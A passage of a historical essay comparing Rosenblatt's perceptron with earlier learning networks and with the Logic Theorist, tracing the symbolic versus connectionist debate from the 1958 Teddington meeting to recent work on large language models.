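In the *Psychological Review* paper, Rosenblatt acknowledged his debts to Hebb, Hayek, Uttley and Ashby. He cited Minsky only for a paper on finite automata, which he listed among the "logical contrivances" he wanted to replace. He did not cite Farley, Clark or Rochester, although their work was the closest to his own. The omission may have been innocent, because Farley and Clark had published in engineering proceedings and Rosenblatt was a psychologist.

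By 1961 Rosenblatt had corrected this in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where he wrote that Farley and Clark were the first to simulate learning successfully in a statistically connected network, and that their mechanism for generalization was "essentially identical to that found in simple perceptrons". He credited Alfonso Shimbel and Anatol Rapoport with the first systematic analysis of randomly organized networks, in 1948. He also noted that models by Beurle, Taylor and Uttley already had receptors, associative elements and output neurons, the same basic plan as the perceptron. He described the perceptron as "a relative newcomer to this field" and disclaimed any uniqueness for its basic assumptions.

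### Which version of the claim survives

The table compares the systems on the six conditions. The last two rows list the 1958 and 1960 perceptrons separately because Rosenblatt did not have the error-correction rule or the convergence theorem when he published his first papers.

| System | Adjustable weights | Labelled examples | Neuron-like network | Working run | Proof of success | New patterns |
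|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (1805), Fisher (1936) | yes | yes | no | by hand | yes, gives the best fit by its own criterion | yes |
| Turing (1948) | on-off connections | no | yes | only for another design, on paper | no | no |
| Minsky's SNARC (1951) | yes | no, reward | yes | yes | no | none reported |
| Farley and Clark (1954–55) | yes | in effect | yes | yes | no | yes, all 256 patterns |
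| Rochester and colleagues (1956) | yes | no | yes | yes | no | not tested |
| Uttley (1956) | counts | yes | partly | small models | no | yes, within limits |
| Samuel (by 1959) | yes | no, look-ahead scores | no | yes | no | yes, in play |
| Perceptron, 1958 | yes | yes | yes | yes | formulas for average accuracy | predicted, no counts published |
| Perceptron, 1960 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, if a solution exists | yes |

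Legendre and Fisher obtained weights from examples before Rosenblatt, so the perceptron was not the first model to do so. It was not the first neural network to do so either. The SNARC was a neural network with adjustable weights in 1951, and Farley and Clark's simulation had both adjustable weights and what amounts to labels. Farley and Clark also published a test on unseen patterns, with counts, three years before Rosenblatt's first papers, which contained no such counts.

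Rosenblatt has a claim to being first in two narrower senses. By 1958 he had a mathematical theory that predicted, from a learning network's wiring, how accurately it would classify patterns it had not seen. None of the earlier networks had such a theory. By 1960 he also had a rule for training a neural network and a theorem that the rule would find correct weights whenever they existed. This second claim needs some qualification, because the 1960 proof was not rigorous and Agmon's work on linear inequalities came earlier, though it was not about learning.

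A third possibility is to call the perceptron the first system to meet all six conditions together. This is true among the systems in the table, but it is less impressive than it seems because the conditions describe the perceptron, and almost any machine would be the first to match a list of its own features. The combination did matter to some extent, because the parts helped one another. The proof made it worth asking why training failed on a given task, and a network of many units could learn tasks that Fisher's four measurements could not express.

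### Why the perceptron is remembered

Some of the earlier work was hard to find. Turing's report went unpublished for more than twenty years. Minsky told Web of Stories that his thesis was never published, that he knew of perhaps three copies, and that nobody had followed up its ideas. The thesis may have been somewhat easier to get than he suggested, since its library record has a University Microfilms number, so other researchers could have ordered a copy. But few did, and Minsky himself lost interest. He told Web of Stories that he had turned to symbolic reasoning by about 1954.

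Farley and Clark published openly, but they did not build a research programme around their network. Their 1955 paper ends with advice on designing better computers for such simulations, and Clark became known chiefly as a computer designer. They also gave the network no name of its own, calling it only a "self-organizing system". According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, they were apparently the first to use that term, but it soon came to refer to a whole field instead of their machine.

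Rosenblatt, by contrast, had a distinctive name for his model, Navy funding, a press demonstration, a machine that people could photograph, and a group that worked on the subject for more than a decade. He also set out the theory in one long book. Even his opponents helped spread the name. Minsky and Papert called their critique *Perceptrons*, so for years anyone who wanted to know why neural networks had gone out of fashion came across Rosenblatt's term.

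The convergence theorem is probably the main reason the perceptron has stayed in textbooks. It is short, surprising and easy to teach, and it applies to a single unit that students can work through by hand. The textbook perceptron combines the name from 1957, the network from 1958, the error-correction rule from 1960 and Novikoff's proof from 1963. Course notes often date all of these to 1958. Anyone who then compares the textbook perceptron with Farley and Clark's 1955 network is comparing an early experiment with the result of six years of work by Rosenblatt and others.

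## Knowledge learned from examples and knowledge written as rules

Rosenblatt argued in 1958 that a system should acquire its knowledge from experience, and he was arguing with theorists who drew wiring diagrams for brains. Accounts of the perceptron often present it instead as the rival of programs that follow hand-written rules. Programs that reasoned with symbols already existed, but Rosenblatt cited nothing about the best known of them, although a paper on it had appeared three issues earlier in the same volume of *Psychological Review* as his own.

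### Stored records and new pathways

Rosenblatt's choice between coded records and pathways was also a choice between two accounts of recognition. A brain that keeps records has to compare an input with them, find the one that matches and then look up the response. If the brain instead has a pathway from the input to a response, a familiar input activates the response as it passes through the network, without a lookup.

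If a machine stores 1,000 pictures from a retina of 400 points, checking a new picture against all of them takes 400,000 comparisons of points, and twice as many if the library doubles. A perceptron with 500 A-units needs 5,000 additions per picture, however many pictures it has learned from. But it can become less accurate on old patterns as it learns new ones, whereas the library keeps every picture.

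Rosenblatt traced his position to British empiricism, the tradition that derives knowledge from experience. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, quote the historian Margaret Boden, who dates connectionism to the 1740s, when David Hartley explained thinking by associations in the brain. To suit this tradition, Rosenblatt used "response" to mean any distinguishable state of the organism, including activity in a cluster of brain cells, so a stimulus could lead to an idea as well as to a movement.

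Rosenblatt's reasons for taking this side were mostly biological. He cited evidence that memories have no single location, and he complained that the rival models needed exact timing and cells that fired only for implausibly specific stimuli. He also objected that they relied on variables nobody had found in nerve tissue, though the same was true of his own variable V.

### How the Logic Theorist found a proof

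In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Its memory held the axioms of Whitehead and Russell's logic treatise *Principia Mathematica* and any theorems it had already proved.

The laws of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful, so the programmers gave the Logic Theorist four methods, which it always tried in the same order.

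| Method | To prove | Find a stored theorem | Then prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | any expression | that becomes the expression when its variables are replaced | nothing more |
| Detachment | B | "A implies B" | A |
| Forward chaining | "a implies c" | "a implies b" | "b implies c" |
| Backward chaining | "a implies c" | "b implies c" | "a implies b" |

Newell and his co-authors worked through the proof of "p implies p". The program's memory contains the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". The program first tries substitution but finds no suitable theorem.

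The program then tries detachment, which requires a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)". Substituting not-p for q in the stored theorem "p implies (q or p)" gives "p implies (not-p or p)". Since "not-p or p" is the definition of "p implies p", this is the same as "p implies (p implies p)". The program would then have to prove p, which is impossible because p stands for any statement, including false ones.

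The program finds "p implies (p or p)" by forward chaining, which leaves it to prove "(p or p) implies p". It tries substitution again on this new problem and finds the axiom, which completes the proof.

A search like this could easily run forever, so the program did not try every theorem in its memory. It first computed a short description of each expression, consisting of the number of levels, distinct variables and places for variables. For example, "p implies (p or p)" and "q implies (q implies q)" have the same description. The program attempted substitution only in theorems whose description resembled that of the problem, which was about one in ten.

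Newell and colleagues gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia* in order, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. They estimated that an exhaustive search, the main alternative they had devised, would need hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes.

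The Logic Theorist used the kind of coded memory that Rosenblatt opposed. It kept explicit records, and one of its main routines matched them against the problem.

### The two designs compared

The Logic Theorist stores each piece of knowledge in a particular place, with Theorem 2.03 of *Principia* as an expression in one location and the instructions for forward chaining in another. In a perceptron, a training picture changes the value of every A-unit it activates. Each value adds up the effects of many pictures, so no single part of the Mark I stored what a square looks like.

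People supplied nearly all of the Logic Theorist's knowledge. The programmers wrote its methods, their order and the similarity test, and gave it the axioms. The program added only the theorems it proved. For the Mark I perceptron, people wrote the learning rule, a random-number program chose the wiring, and the training examples set the 512 weights.

Adding a theorem to the Logic Theorist leaves the others unchanged, and the experimenters could delete theorems just as easily. A correction to a perceptron changes units that other patterns also use, which is why some corrections in the OR run in the account of error correction undid earlier progress. The Logic Theorist's stored theorems could still interfere by slowing its search. It took about 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, but about 15 minutes with just the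 axioms and Theorem 2.16.

The two designs also fail differently when they lose part of their memory. Newell and colleagues removed the proved theorems to imitate a new student, but the experiment also shows the effect of damage. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds when it had all the earlier theorems, but found no proof when it had only the axioms. When the experimenters restored Theorem 2.03 alone, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. A fault in the matching routine would have been worse, since all four methods used it.

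Rosenblatt predicted that a damaged perceptron would instead lose a little of everything it had learned. The nine-point perceptron described earlier chose "top" over "bottom" for its test pattern because six strengthened A-units supported "top" and one supported "bottom". If all values started at zero and each A-unit now has an even chance of failing, "top" still wins with a probability of 120/128, or about 94%. The two responses tie in 7 of the 128 cases, and "bottom" wins in one. On the larger task of telling horizontal bars from vertical ones, a perceptron that lost 200 of its 300 A-units should do about as well as one built with 100, so its expected accuracy would fall from 0.998 to about 0.96.

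This advantage depends partly on comparing a network with a program that has no protection against faults. An engineer can store three copies of every theorem and use the majority version. The mathematician John von Neumann had already studied how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, in work that Rosenblatt cited. Perceptrons tolerate faults without anyone planning for it, as long as they have many more units than the task requires.

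The Logic Theorist was comparatively easy to read. The experimenters could have it print every subproblem and every method it tried, in as much detail as they liked. Stefferud (1963), in *The Logic Theory Machine*, published an annotated listing of a rewritten version for students to learn from. But Newell and colleagues admitted that the program was so complex that a person could predict its behaviour in detail only by working through its instructions by hand.

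Anyone could also read the positions of the Mark I's potentiometers, but they would have learned little from them. A value of +3 meant that some random scattering of points, which had no name, counted towards an answer. The learned umbrella weights of 1, 3 and 1 are much easier to interpret because a person had named the signs before training began, so anyone can see that the barometer counts most.

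The Logic Theorist handled relations easily because its theorems contained variables. It could apply "p implies (q or p)" to any two expressions, however long or new. A simple perceptron has no variables and must learn a relation such as "left of" arrangement by arrangement. The perceptron is better with unfamiliar patterns. It gives some answer to any pattern of light, and the answer is often right if the pattern overlaps with the training examples, whereas the Logic Theorist could not process a smudged or misspelled formula. However, a perceptron can be wrong without any sign of it, while the Logic Theorist, given a well-formed formula, either found a valid proof or stopped without one.

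### Programs that learned and networks that people designed

The Logic Theorist learned by the usual psychological definition, which is a lasting change in the response to the same stimulus. Newell and colleagues emphasized this, and their experiment with Theorem 2.12 supports the claim. The program also recorded which subproblems it had failed to solve, so as not to try them again, and one variant recorded which theorems had been useful with each method and tried those first. Storing theorems helped with new problems, which storing whole proofs would not have done, since a proof is useful only for the theorem it proves.

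"Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine" (1957) describes the Logic Theorist as "primarily a performance machine". The program could not acquire a new method or improve the descriptions it used to judge similarity, and nobody trained it with labelled examples. Samuel's checkers program went further by adjusting numerical weights from its own play. A single program could therefore contain both written and learned knowledge.

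The perceptron also combined learned weights with choices made by people. Rosenblatt had to choose the thresholds and the numbers of connections, and the best choice depended on the task. The experimenter decided which classes existed and which examples to show, including whether to show squares to a machine that was learning circles. A person also wrote the learning rule, which ran as an ordinary program on the IBM 704.

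That rule would still run unchanged on any other two classes. Parts of the Logic Theorist, such as its list of subproblems and the routine that chooses among them, are almost as general. But its four methods would be useless for telling a square from a circle, so somebody would have to write new ones. The difference is large but one of degree, and it lies in how much knowledge about a particular task a person has to state in advance.

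### Who the opponents were in 1958

Rosenblatt opposed the brain models of Nicolas Rashevsky, McCulloch, Pitts, Culbertson, Stephen Kleene and Minsky, which he called "logical contrivances". He also opposed the theory of coded memory, which he attributed to Culbertson, Rashevsky and the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler. None of the works he listed was a program for reasoning with symbols. He may not have seen the *Psychological Review* paper by Newell and colleagues, since the journal received his own in April 1958, but earlier papers on the Logic Theorist had been in print since 1956.

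Newell and colleagues criticized opponents they called associationists for picturing the brain as a passive "switchboard" that stimuli alter, so that it responds differently to later ones. They preferred to picture a brain that stores complex strategies, which a stimulus only has to call up. A few months later Rosenblatt described the nervous system in almost the terms they had criticized, as "an intricate switching network".

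The two papers do conflict on how strongly a working mechanism supports a theory. Newell and colleagues knew the objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes, but replied that a working mechanism was still strong evidence for a theory when no rival theory could supply one. Rosenblatt thought that it proved very little. Later developments have favoured Rosenblatt's view, since programs now prove theorems by many methods that resemble neither the Logic Theorist nor a student of logic.

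He was less convincing when he objected that a designed system reveals little beyond what its designer built into it. The Logic Theorist tried substitution on every promising theorem first, so it overlooked theorems that would have been useful for detachment. Psychologists called a similar habit in people "set". In the program, the habit followed from the need to search in some order, and the programmers described such effects as unintended by-products. They could compare the program with people only qualitatively, because no laboratory data then allowed a closer comparison.

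Otherwise, Rosenblatt and Newell's group were answering different questions. Newell and colleagues wrote that finding the neural mechanisms behind their processes was a task for another level of theory, which left room for work like Rosenblatt's.

### The Teddington meeting

Both approaches were on the programme of a symposium on "The Mechanisation of Thought Processes", which the National Physical Laboratory held at Teddington, near London, from 24 to 27 November 1958. Rosenblatt presented two theorems about statistical separability. The Science Museum Group's entry for the proceedings lists Minsky on heuristic programming and John McCarthy on common sense in the same section as Ashby on habituation and Uttley on conditional probability in nervous systems. The organizers evidently did not think the two approaches needed separate sessions.

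In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy, a mathematician at MIT, proposed the "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. His example was a person who is at home, has a car and wants to get to the airport. The program would hold these facts as sentences, along with general facts about walking and driving, and deduce what to do next. A later note describes the paper as probably the first on "logical AI", in which the machine uses logic to represent what it knows. In the Logic Theorist, logic was only the subject matter, and much of the program's skill was in its procedures.

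McCarthy also wanted machines that learned from experience, but he thought a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. He doubted that nerve nets were a good starting point because a small and sensible change in behaviour rarely corresponds to a simple change in a net. Someone who discovers that a barometer sticks on Mondays could tell the advice taker so in a sentence, but the umbrella weights have no place for that fact. His objection is close to the later case against learned weights, though he said much the same about Turing machines and ordinary computer programs.

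The sharpest attack in the printed discussion came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on logic and language. He said that McCarthy's paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which the statistician I. J. Good had recently proposed, and that the first part of the paper rested on unclear philosophical assumptions. Bar-Hillel worked with formal languages himself, so he was hardly defending networks against symbols.

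Time magazine's report on the meeting, *Machines with Experience*, described computers as "mental defectives" that "do not learn by experience". Samuel's program and the July demonstration of the perceptron had already made that out of date. The symbolic researchers were also interested in vision. In a progress report after the meeting, McCarthy and Minsky wrote that members of their group at MIT were starting on programs to describe the objects in pictures. A description can state that one object is to the left of another, the kind of judgement Rosenblatt had said the perceptron could not make.

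### How the contrast hardened

In the 1960s the two approaches competed for people and money, and Minsky and Papert's 1969 book sharpened the dispute. The dispute over principle took its familiar form later. In 1958 Newell and colleagues claimed that their processes were sufficient to solve problems. In 1976 Newell and Simon claimed that a system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action. By this stronger claim, a network can be intelligent only if it also manipulates symbols.

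Connectionists made an equally exclusive claim in the 1980s, after back-propagation had revived their field. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes how they tried to explain behaviour without building in rules, variables or symbols, and how many expected networks to make such notions obsolete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also dates the ambition to replace formal rules to the late twentieth century. The meaning of "connectionist" had widened since Rosenblatt, who used it for a view of how the brain stores memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines connectionism as a movement that hopes to explain intellectual abilities in general using neural networks.

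Von der Malsburg (2023) writes in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the most pointed statement of the controversy in 1988. In their "classical" theory, a mental state is a string of symbols, and a program of rules turns one string into another. The Logic Theorist fits this description closely.

Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on a property of thought they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can understand "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". If the mind builds sentences from symbols, this is expected, because the same parts and rule produce both. But a network might learn one sentence without the other, just as a simple perceptron can learn to recognize "circle left of square" without learning to recognize "square left of circle". They concluded that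 a network could explain thought only by implementing a symbolic system.

### The debate after large networks

Neural networks now do many things that their critics thought they could not. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) concludes that, in practice, networks with enough computing power have overcome many of the supposed limits of connectionism. *The New Associationism* (2026) observes that critics of connectionism seem to have "backed the wrong horse", now that such systems win at chess and Go and solve Olympiad mathematics. But it calls for drawing a more careful lesson from this success than simply applauding it.

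*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) defends the older argument while accepting that connectionist models are the basis of large language models. The success of these models alone cannot refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who asked why the two abilities always come together in people. A network that has learned both from a vast amount of text does not answer that question. Their further suggestion, that networks without built-in symbols would be too limited to be worth pursuing as models of thought, looks much weaker than it did in 1988.

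Guest and Martin instead distinguish between connectionists before and after about 2010, when large networks became practical. The earlier group used models to work out what a theory implies, and warned that a good fit to data does not make a model the true explanation. Guest and Martin find that many later researchers make prediction the goal. They quote one who holds that understanding a phenomenon means, first and foremost, predicting all the variance that can be explained.

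Rosenblatt distrusted theories that succeeded by adjusting constants, so he belongs mainly with the earlier group. He would probably have said that a network with millions of weights fitted to brain recordings matches the data very well but is incomplete as a theory.

Models trained in 2026 have taken the old tradeoff between learning and readability much further. They have acquired abilities that nobody knew how to write as rules, but those abilities depend on billions of weights that nobody can read as a list of instructions. The models can also write out their reasoning in words, which resembles the printed record of the Logic Theorist. Newell and colleagues noted that the Logic Theorist's record had an important advantage over a person thinking aloud, because they could determine exactly how it corresponded to the processes inside the machine. Readers of a language model's written reasoning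 have no such guarantee, so in this respect they are like a psychologist listening to a human subject. When the model writes a formal proof, however, a simple program can check every line without anyone understanding the weights that produced it.
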